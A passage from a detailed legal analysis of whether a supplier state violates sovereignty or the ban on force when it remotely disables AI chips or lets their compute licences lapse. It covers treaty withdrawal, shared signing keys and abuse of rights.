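An off-command that burned out fuses in the 100,000 chips would clearly meet this test. A command that paused them seems to fall in the area of disagreement, because no part would be broken and a new signature would restart them. But the owners could not produce that signature. If the agency never did, they would have to buy other chips to regain their computing power, much as they would have to replace a broken hard drive.

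Most published national positions would help the state using the chips argue that stopping them violates its sovereignty. Costa Rica's definition of a violation includes making an operating system stop working as intended. The Czech list that CCDCOE republishes includes disruption of infrastructure that significantly affects the economy or public health. Canada weighs the scope, scale and severity of the disruption, and Germany excludes functional impairments below a certain level of impact. Stopping 100,000 chips would probably meet Germany's threshold, though stopping one probably would not.

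In January 2024 the African Union's 55 member states went further, adopting a common position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, whatever the effects. That is more states than have published positions of their own, so the supplier state cannot dismiss the strict view as marginal.

### Entering a device and stopping it

A lapsed licence causes the same loss of function as a command that pauses the chips. If loss of function alone decided whether sovereignty had been violated, the two designs would be equally unlawful.

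Rule 4, however, covers cyber operations, and the older examples that Schmitt and Vihul collect all involve something entering or acting in another state's territory: an aircraft, a work party, radioactive fallout, a police officer making an arrest. Loss of function helps to measure how serious such an intrusion is. Most governments do not consider an intrusion without much harm a violation, and nothing in their statements suggests that harm alone would be one. A rule based only on harm would also cover a government ordering a company to stop providing software updates or security certificates to foreign customers. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the Dutch view that a state may cut off foreign users' access to its servers.

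The user state's best reply is that the intrusion happened earlier. The expiry code is already on its territory, and the Dutch letter extends a state's exclusive authority to software there. On the Tallinn approach, planting dormant code in a foreign system does not by itself violate sovereignty on the territorial ground, but the violation can be complete once the code stops the system, even if the code arrived earlier.

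This reply succeeds if the timer was undisclosed, because the user state admitted the chips without knowing that they contained a foreign agency's instruction to stop. It may also succeed if a firmware update adds licensing to chips that someone already owns, unless the owners and their government agreed to it. It is weak in the running case, because the expiry code arrived openly in goods that the companies ordered and the user state let in.

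Some chips may fetch their instructions instead of waiting for them, for example by contacting the agency's server once a day. If the agency leaves a signed stop order there and a chip downloads it, the agency can say that it sent nothing abroad. That would be a poor defence, as it would be for a state that put malicious code on a website and waited for foreign officials to download it. In both cases the state wrote the instruction that changed the foreign machine. If the chip instead finds no licence on the server, the agency has supplied no new instruction, and the chip follows the one it already had.

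### What agreeing to the timer changes

As with intervention, the companies' agreement to the 30-day limit does not count as their government's consent. The Dutch letter gives the example of police work, where states have traditionally regarded the use of investigative powers across a border as a violation of sovereignty unless the other country explicitly permitted it, by treaty or some other instrument. Under the International Law Commission's articles, even a government's own consent excuses only acts within the limits of that consent.

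The companies' agreement still changes the facts a court would apply the rule to. The code is in the user state because the companies agreed to it, and when a licence lapses the agency does nothing else there, so nothing else needs explaining. The agreement also makes it harder to say that the chips failed to work "as intended", since buyer and seller both intended them to stop on day 30.

Each off-command is a new act on foreign territory, so it needs its own justification, even if the contract disclosed the off-switch. The supplier state could also argue here that the chip was working as intended when it shut down. That argument goes too far, because disclosing an off-switch would then let a foreign government stop machines whenever it liked without the host state's permission.

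### Governmental functions

Under the other part of Rule 4, an operation can violate sovereignty without damaging anything. The experts agreed unanimously that a state may not use cyber operations to interfere with or take over functions central to another state's independence. Their examples include delivering social services, running elections, collecting taxes and conducting national defence.

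Suppose the user state's tax authority uses 2,000 of the chips. An off-command that stopped tax collection would be interference even if the pause did not count as loss of function under the territorial test. A lapse would have the same consequences, but it would again involve no cyber operation, which the rule requires.

The user state has a more interesting argument based on *usurpation*. In the 1928 *Island of Palmas* award, the arbitrator Max Huber described independence as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory to the exclusion of every other state. Deciding who may use a computer, and for how long, looks like regulation. An export licence can also restrict how a foreign buyer uses the goods, but the supplier state's officials normally cannot enforce those restrictions inside the buyer's country. A licensed chip enforces the agency's decision there automatically,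 and Schmitt and Vihul list enforcing one's laws abroad among the recognised violations of sovereignty.

If this argument is right, the supplier state was violating the user state's sovereignty throughout the two years of steady renewals, and the lapse only made the violation visible. The user state would have to explain why it admitted the chips and did not object. The argument is stronger if the timer was hidden, or if the agency attached rules about the chips' use that were unrelated to export control.

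### How lawyers recognise force

The International Court of Justice looks at an operation's *scale and effects* to decide whether it was an armed attack. The Dutch government applies the same test when it compares cyber operations with conventional violence under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the threat or use of force. The official advisers whom its letter quotes on trade suspensions add that the ban covers armed force with a real or potential physical impact, not purely economic, diplomatic or political pressure.

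Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of 'Use of Force'*, reaches a similar result from the text and drafting of the Charter. Many newly independent states argued in the 1960s that economic pressure could be as dangerous to them as weapons. The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 did not settle the disagreement, so she relies on the 1945 decision to leave economic measures out of the Charter's prohibition of force. In her account, force requires physical effects but not a weapon or any release of physical energy, so a command sent to a computer can qualify.

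The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors for judging whether a borderline operation is a use of force. The Netherlands endorses them as indications, not binding criteria. The table applies them to the running case.

| Factor | Off-command | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Depends on what the chips were doing | The same |
| Immediacy | The chips stop at once | The chips stop within 30 days of the last licence |
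| Directness | The command stops the chips | The built-in limit stops the chips |
| Invasiveness | The agency reaches into foreign machines | The agency enters nothing |
| Measurability of effects | Easy to count stopped chips, harder to trace later harm | The same |
| Military character | None, unless armed forces use the chips | The same |
| State involvement | A government agency decides | The same |
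| Presumptive legality | Disabling foreign equipment is not an ordinary trade measure | Refusing supply normally is |

Invasiveness separates the two designs most clearly, while directness separates them less than one might expect. Pobjie defines directness as a lack of intermediate steps between an act and its result. A delayed effect can still be direct under her definition, since some of the worst effects of a nuclear weapon come late. The 30-day countdown therefore does not make a lapse indirect. Once the chips stop, the chain of events leading to any injury is also the same under both designs.

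### Whether an omission can be force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires states to "refrain" from force, and a state normally breaks a duty to refrain by doing something. This supports the position of a supplier state that lets licences lapse. Article 41 also supports the supplier's position, because it lists interrupting economic relations and communications among the measures that do not involve armed force.

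The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression complicates this reading, because it includes some rather passive conduct. Pobjie (2024), in *Defining Prohibited Force*, examines several items on the list that fit the ordinary idea of force badly:

- **Troops that stay too long.** A state's forces may commit aggression merely by remaining in a country after the agreement that admitted them has ended. But they are armed forces on foreign soil, and the state has a duty to withdraw them.
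- **Territory lent to an attacker.** A state may commit aggression by allowing another state to attack a third from its territory. Pobjie reports that this takes something close to active collusion, so failing to prevent the attack is not enough.
- **A blockade that nobody challenges.** Warships may close a port without firing a shot. The blockade still rests on a readiness to fire at ships that try to pass.

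The blockade is the most useful comparison. An embargo stops only the supplier's own trade, whereas a blockade also stops everyone else's. A licence check resembles a blockade in that no third country can supply a licence the chips will accept. But the supplier state excludes other suppliers through cryptography, without threatening anyone who tries to help. None of the three examples supports treating a mere failure to supply something as a use of force.

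Scholars disagree about whether very small uses of force fall under Article 2(4). Pobjie reports that Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell think there is a minimum threshold, while Tom Ruys thinks there is not. Their examples are border incursions, hot pursuit and similar incidents in which a state plainly acts, so even Ruys's broad reading does not make an omission a use of force.

Defining force more broadly could also expand the right of self-defence, which is a reason not to do it. A state may use force in self-defence when the force used against it is grave enough to be an armed attack. During the drafting of the 1970 declaration, even some states that wanted a broader definition worried about this effect. If withholding licences were force, a government might claim that it could lawfully bomb the agency that had stopped issuing them.

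### A lapse that halts AI training

Suppose all 100,000 chips are training one large model when their licences run out. The company loses weeks of work and a lot of money, and a rival in another country overtakes it. Nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks.

Withholding a licence is not force under any of the accounts above. In a Lieber Institute post, Gary Corn (co-author of the article on sovereignty) and Eric Jensen consider the sabotage of AI data, which would be more aggressive, and still think it is unlikely to be force.

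An off-command that paused the same chips would probably not be a use of force either. North Korea has repeatedly jammed the satellite navigation signals that South Korean aircraft and ships rely on. Pobjie notes that when South Korea complained to the UN Security Council in 2016, it called the jamming a provocation and a threat to its security but did not invoke Article 2(4) or self-defence. One complaint does not settle whether temporary effects can count as force, but it suggests that governments hesitate to call them that.

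The user state would have a stronger case against an off-command in two situations. If the command destroyed the chips, the physical damage might qualify as a use of force. The Lieber Institute post mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many lawyers have called it a use of force, although no state has. The case would also be stronger if the losses were grave enough to fall under the Dutch government's possible exception for economic damage, but that would probably require losses to the whole economy, not just to one AI company.

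### A lapse that shuts down hospitals and the power grid

Suppose 20,000 of the chips run the software that balances the user state's power grid and monitors its intensive-care patients. Two weeks before the licences expire, the health ministry warns the agency that patients will die. The agency issues no new licences, the chips stop, the power fails in two cities, and 40 patients die.

A command to disable chips would probably be a use of force if it proximately caused death, injury or significant destruction. Corn and Taylor, who read the law on sovereignty narrowly, still say it is generally accepted that cyber activities with these effects count as force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the example of disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash.

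Pobjie's account leaves some doubt. She would exclude operations that disrupt an electricity grid because their physical effects are too indirect, though she recognises that a power cut at a hospital can injure people. In this example, patients die only after the chips stop, the grid becomes unstable, the power fails and the hospital's generators run out of fuel. An off-command that stopped the monitoring of intensive-care patients would involve fewer steps. The agency's foreknowledge does not make the harm more direct, but it would help to show hostile intent, which Pobjie treats as an indication of force, not a requirement.

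The user state can again rely on the Dutch view that effects matter and methods do not, and argue that a lapse should be treated like disabling the chips because it causes the same deaths. But the Dutch letter is about when a cyber operation can be force although no one fires a weapon, so it considers effects only where there is an operation. Without that limit, a state would be using force if it stopped exporting a medicine knowing that foreign patients would die. When the International Court of Justice ordered the United States in 2018 to let medicines reach Iran, it relied on a treaty of friendship and not on the ban on force.

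The comparison with medicine leaves out the built-in timer, however, and the time-bomb objection is strongest on this point. Suppose the supplier state had encouraged hospitals to rely on the chips because it planned to stop them during a future conflict. A court could treat the sale, the timer and the lapse as one hostile scheme, and the delay would not excuse the supplier state. The same reasoning applies more easily to an undisclosed timer. According to the Lieber Institute post, the United States supplied sabotaged software to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Historians dispute the story, but if hidden code in exported goods did cause such an explosion, it would hardly matter that nobody sent a command to trigger it.

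Without such a plan, the fatal lapse is probably not a use of force, so the user state could not respond with military self-defence. It would still have other claims. The agency may have breached a duty to warn of a known danger, as Albania did, or have intervened unlawfully if it used the patients' lives to extract a concession. The Security Council could also act, since it may respond to a threat to the peace without finding that anyone used force.

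In the table, "settled" means that governments and scholars broadly agree on the principle. No court has ruled on any of the five cases.

| Case | Sovereignty | Force, if only AI training stops | Force, if patients die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent expiry | Probably no violation; disputed whether foreign licensing usurps a governmental function | Settled: no | Disputed; probably no |
| Refusal of a renewal request | As for silent expiry, because the reply changes nothing on the chip | Settled: no | Disputed; probably no |
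| Early revocation | As for an off-command if the agency sends a cancellation; as for silent expiry if it withholds a daily licence | Largely settled: no | Disputed; depends on the method in the same way |
| Off-command | Disputed; a violation for most governments with a published view if the harm is serious, but not for the United Kingdom | Largely settled for a pause: no. Disputed if chips are destroyed | Probably yes; disputed if many steps separate the command from the deaths |
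| Undisclosed timer | Disputed; probably a violation once the chips stop, for governments that accept the rule | Largely settled for a pause: no | Disputed; probably yes if the supplier meant to cause such harm |

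## Licence terms that change the legal answer

In the running case, companies buy chips with a disclosed 30-day limit, and a government agency renews the licences at its discretion. A court could reach a different result for compute licences that expire on other terms, because the terms determine what the buyers received and what, if anything, the supplier state promised.

### Disclosure, ownership and renewal

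Disclosing the expiry date supports premise 1, while hiding it undermines that premise. For governments that treat sovereignty as a separate rule, hiding the date also undermines premise 4. American courts penalised vendors for hidden timers in software for much the same reason.

A buyer cannot confirm a 30-day limit by reading the contract, since the firmware might contain a second, secret limit. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, objects that other countries could not verify that the United States had kept no backdoors for itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose publishing the whole design so that outsiders could audit it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that even this may not satisfy a suspicious government. They mention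 speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and suggest that rival states could design some components together. If the user state's own engineers had inspected the chips, its government could hardly claim that only the companies knew of the limit.

Premises 1 and 3 are easier to defend if the companies lease the chips for the term of the licence than if they buy them outright. Vipra sees temporary licences as part of a wider erosion of ownership, in which sellers of digital products claim a right to control or delete what customers have paid for.

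Renewal terms matter most for premise 3. If a treaty obliges the agency to renew whenever an owner has filed a usage report and passed a location check, refusing an owner who has done both breaches the treaty. If the same conditions appear only in a contract or in the supplier state's regulations, a company may be able to sue in the supplier state's courts, but the user state gains no treaty right. Published conditions would still be better evidence of a promise to renew than twenty-four routine renewals.

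Some licence conditions barely limit the supplier's freedom to refuse renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewal could be automatic in normal circumstances, but that the authority could refuse it if a chip moved to a prohibited country, had links to a disallowed user, or came under new export controls. Owners can try to avoid the first two problems, but they cannot prevent new export controls, which the supplier state can adopt whenever it likes.

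*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes fixed thresholds for licensing individual AI agents, programs that act with some independence. An agent would generally need a larger margin of support from the people it affects to start running than to continue. A similar rule for chips would require stronger grounds for refusing a renewal than for refusing a first licence. This would protect users who had built services since getting their first licence.

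Even with fixed conditions, it may be hard to check that the agency applies them equally. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that nobody issued a licence than to prove that one exists, which only requires producing it. Firmware updates raise the same problem, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that proving that none was issued would probably require evidence from every device containing the signing key. A supplier state accused of secretly renewing its allies' licences might therefore be unable to disprove the accusation.

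### Notice, grace periods and exemptions

Giving notice does not create a duty to renew. It helps the supplier state with premise 4, because users who can prepare suffer less harm. It would also satisfy any duty to warn like the one Albania breached. But if the notice comes with a demand that the user state drop its law, it becomes evidence of a threat.

The agency could always give notice by deciding on each renewal ten days before the current licence ends. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for states that voluntarily limit their AI work for a fixed time. Each state would renew its commitment before the old one expired, so the others would have some warning if it meant to stop.

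A grace period is in effect a short extra licence. If the terms guarantee ten days of use after expiry and the agency stops the chips on the third day, it has revoked that extra licence early. If the agency merely allows the extra days as a favour, it can end them without revoking anything it promised.

An exemption for hospitals and power grids would strengthen premise 4 the most, because the supplier state's position is weakest when a lapse kills people. But a chip cannot detect what people do with its results. Aarne and Petrie make this point about malicious use, noting that searching a computer system for weaknesses looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A medical purpose would be just as hard to detect.

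Exempting particular programs is more practical. The FlexHEG fallback rules would allow this for any program the authorities had permanently approved. The 20,000 chips that balance the power grid and monitor intensive-care patients could then continue that work without the agency's help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes another option, a slower minimum level of service that nobody can revoke. That might be enough for billing, but not for monitoring a patient's heartbeat in real time.

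Permanent permissions are risky because the authorities could not withdraw one from a model that later proved dangerous, and could not reliably correct a mistake in the fallback rules. Aarne and Petrie also expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, so hospitals would probably have to rely at first on the agency's promise to keep signing licences for their chips.

### Licence length in numbers

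Suppose the agency stops all renewals on day 0, when the expiry dates of the 100,000 chips' licences are spread evenly over the licence period. If each licence lasts *L* days, 100,000 × *t*/*L* chips have stopped after *t* days, and all have stopped by day *L*. If each chip also holds *R* unused licences, no chip stops for the first *R* × *L* days. In the table, a chip-day is one chip running for one day.

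| Licence | Chips stopped after 7 days | Half have stopped by | All have stopped by | Computing left after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 12 hours | Day 1 | 50,000 chip-days |
| 30 days | 23,333 | Day 15 | Day 30 | 1.5 million chip-days |
| 30 days, with three in reserve | 0 | Day 105 | Day 120 | 10.5 million chip-days |
| 1 year | 1,918 | Day 183 | Day 365 | 18.25 million chip-days |

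A 30-day licence does not guarantee 30 days' warning. If expiry dates are staggered, about 3,300 chips stop on the first day, and the average chip has 15 days left. If the agency instead renews every licence on the first of the month and decides the day before not to renew, the whole fleet stops the next day.

Long licences leave time to negotiate but make sanctions slow. With one-year licences, only about 8,200 of 100,000 chips would have stopped after a month, so a three-month training run could probably finish on the rest. One-day licences act quickly, but a network failure lasting a full day would stop all 100,000 chips. With staggered 30-day licences, a three-day failure would stop 10,000. The agency would also have to sign 36.5 million one-day licences a year.

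The licence length may also change after the sale. Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEG chips should have to install firmware updates about once a month at first, then less often as the software becomes reliable, and perhaps more often again if AI advances very fast. A supplier that could adjust licence lengths in the same way could sell chips with one-year licences and later move them to one-day licences.

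One-day licences let the agency stop the fleet almost as fast as an off-command would. That is some reason to treat the two alike, but speed alone is a poor test. In May 2022 a Russian-owned company stopped selling electricity to Finland within a day of announcing it, yet the company was plainly withholding a supply. Unlike electricity, a licence meets a need that the supplier itself created, but that is equally true of a one-year licence, so it is no reason to treat one-day licences differently.

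Where a rule measures harm, the law could still treat letting a licence lapse like disabling the chips if the effects are similar. If the test for coercion is how severe the pressure is, letting a one-day licence lapse should count against the supplier state almost as heavily as sending an off-command, because users have no time to prepare. The length of the licence does not matter under the rule on sovereignty, because the agency does nothing on the user state's territory when it lets a licence lapse.

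### Who holds the key

If a private vendor holds the key and stops renewing because a customer has not paid, the supplier state has normally done nothing it needs to defend. That changes if the government tells the vendor to stop. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the state directs or controls that conduct. The instruction is also plainly an act, whereas an agency with its own key could let the licence lapse just by not signing a new one. Leaving the key with a vendor that wants to keep renewing may therefore weaken premise 1, although the order to stop could still be lawful in the same way as an export ban.

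Several governments could also share control, and the number of signatures a chip needs would then determine how many governments must refuse to stop it. Petrie and colleagues describe versions that require a licence from one government, a majority or all of them. With three governments, the chips stop only if all three refuse under a one-signature rule, if two refuse under a two-signature rule, and if any one refuses when all three must sign. In general, a chip that needs *k* signatures out of *n* stops once *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse.

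Aarne and Petrie present the one-signature rule as a protection against abuse, because major states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. The rule also makes a lapse look less like inaction, since the governments would probably have to coordinate and might leave records of doing so. If all three governments must sign instead, one can stop the chips by staying silent, and the two that signed have good grounds for denying responsibility.

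If a treaty body holds the key, a refusal to renew is normally the body's own conduct. But under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations, a member can be responsible if it circumvents its own obligation by causing the organisation to do what the member may not. A supplier state that had promised to renew could not escape that promise by steering the treaty body towards a refusal.

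### Renewal under an AI treaty

Two proposals from 2025 would let an international authority control renewal. In the "pause button" plan, a national regulator or treaty body would set a computation quota for each chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the authority could consider current risk levels, the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules before renewing a licence.

The FlexHEG proposal would put a time limit on each chip's rules as well as on its licence. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic version in which a few *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules.

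If the approvers could not agree on new rules before the old ones expired, chips everywhere might stop, and one approver could hold the system "hostage" by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules, although with three approvers, two could still combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each approver keep this veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all major powers.

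A treaty like this would strengthen premise 4, because parties that accept common limits on training are no longer free to exceed them. It would probably weaken premise 3, because states would be unlikely to join without some assurance of licences for those that comply. An approver might withhold its signature to win a concession on fishing rights. That would be a breach if the treaty made compliance the only test for renewal. If the treaty instead let approvers judge "current risk" for themselves, the other parties would have to prove that the approver's stated reason was false.

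### When a state leaves the treaty

Suppose the user state has joined such a treaty, and an international authority licenses that state's 100,000 chips for 30 days at a time. The treaty lets any party leave on twelve months' notice. The user state gives notice because it wants to train larger models than the treaty allows.

A state that gives twelve months' notice of withdrawal remains a party until the notice period ends, so it must respect the training limit and the authority must keep renewing its licences. If the authority stopped renewing them in the first month, it would be punishing the state for using its treaty right to withdraw. The United States made a similar mistake in 1985, when it closed its ports to Nicaraguan ships a year before the treaty between them ended.

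Once the withdrawal takes effect, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases both sides from any further obligation to perform the treaty. If the treaty reserved licences for members, the chips stop within 30 days, and the user state accepted that consequence when it joined. In a harsher precedent from nuclear trade, the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers in Resolution 1887 of 2009 to make buyers agree in advance to return nuclear material and equipment on request if they withdrew from their inspection agreements.

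Losing licences after leaving the treaty looks more like a penalty if the authority still licenses chips in countries that never joined. The same is true if the user state owned the chips before it joined and they ran without a limit until the treaty required new firmware. Leaving would then make the state worse off than if it had never signed. The Vienna Convention preserves rights that parties acquired by carrying out a treaty before it ended, but a claim to future licences would probably need support in the treaty's text.

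A penalty could be lawful, because the remaining members may have no legal obligations to a former member. Their legal position would be weaker if they offered to resume renewals on condition that it rejoined. A state is free to decide whether to join a treaty unless another obligation requires it to, so the dispute would again depend on whether the pressure was coercive.

Shorter licences make the right to leave less useful. If the authority issues staggered one-year licences up to the exit date, chips keep running for an average of six months after it, compared with 15 days under 30-day licences. Aarne and Petrie consider it an advantage that no state could suddenly abandon enforced rules. A state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones. A state without a chip industry would keep its legal right to leave but would lose most of its AI computing power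 if it left.

The departing state might also be an approver. The FlexHEG design puts the approvers' public keys into each chip's guarantee processor during assembly, so every chip would still need the former member's signature for any new rule. The other approvers could extend the old rules by majority but not change them. The treaty would need a way to remove a former member's key, and engineers would have to build that into the chips from the start.

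### Good faith and abuse of rights

If documents showed that the supplier state had chosen expiring licences on its lawyers' advice, to avoid the rules on disabling equipment abroad, the user state might argue that this was bad faith. States must perform their treaties in good faith, but the International Court of Justice held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. In the running case no treaty promises renewal, so good faith cannot create a duty to renew.

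The user state could also invoke *abuse of rights*, the idea that a state may not use a legal right for an improper purpose, such as evading an obligation. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, considered this idea in a dispute over customs-free zones on the French side of the Swiss border. France could police the border, but the court warned that it must not evade its duty to maintain the zones by disguising a customs barrier as a police cordon. The court added that it could not presume such an abuse.

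In 1926 the same court decided a case about a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia. Germany had transferred the factory to a private company in December 1919, after signing the Treaty of Versailles but before the treaty came into force. Poland, which later took over German state property in the area, argued that the transfer deprived it of the factory. The court held that Germany had still been free to dispose of its property and that Poland had not shown any misuse of that right.

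The Chorzów case supports the reply that choosing a lawful means is not evasion. A government that imposes an embargo because it may not use force also lets the law guide its choice, which is the law's purpose. If the rule on sovereignty forbids acting on machines in another country, a supplier state that refrains from doing so is obeying the rule. The supplier may also have chosen expiry because an owner could block a command to disable the chips.

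The French zones would be a better precedent for the user state if a treaty banned remote disablement but did not mention expiry. Suppose the supplier state used a firmware update to shorten licences from 30 days to one day, and let them all lapse during the next dispute. It would have complied with the treaty's wording while achieving almost exactly what it prohibited. A court would have much more reason to find an abuse there than in the running case, where the 30-day term was in place from the start.

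### Lasting power over the buyer

Even if no single lapse is unlawful, the supplier keeps its power for as long as the chips need licences. Kellerman connects chip controls with *weaponised interdependence*, a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a state controlling a central point in an economic network can use it to coerce others. In August 2020, for example, the United States disrupted supplies to the Chinese company Huawei by threatening to cut Taiwanese and South Korean firms off from American chip technology if they kept supplying it. Compute licences would extend that leverage to chips that buyers already own.

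Vipra expects governments to use such controls beyond their original purpose, for instance to stop ordinary commercial activity that they find inconvenient. Merely having this power probably breaches no rule, since states may sell on terms that leave a buyer dependent. But it exposes a weakness in premise 4. A government whose licences come up for renewal every month may drop a law that it knows the supplier dislikes, even if nobody has threatened it. Under the definition of coercion that requires a demand, this would not count as coercion, even though the pressure had worked.

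Aarne and Petrie accept that such control has great potential for abuse. Besides shared signatures and permanent exemptions, they propose limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips and keeping it out of personal devices. They also argue that governments would impose some oversight anyway if they were convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. Vipra doubts that hardware can make rival states trust one another, and cites international relations research suggesting that trust has to come before an agreement.

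Buyers may respond by making their own chips. Vipra points out that India, China and the European Union support RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that reduces dependence on licensed technology. If they succeed, a supplier's threats will matter less, but that could take many years. Kellerman reports that the EU wanted to produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030 and was on course for 11.7%. Until it has an alternative, a government that wants a share of the signing keys or a permanent exemption for its hospitals should ask for it before its companies install the chips, while it can still refuse to buy them.
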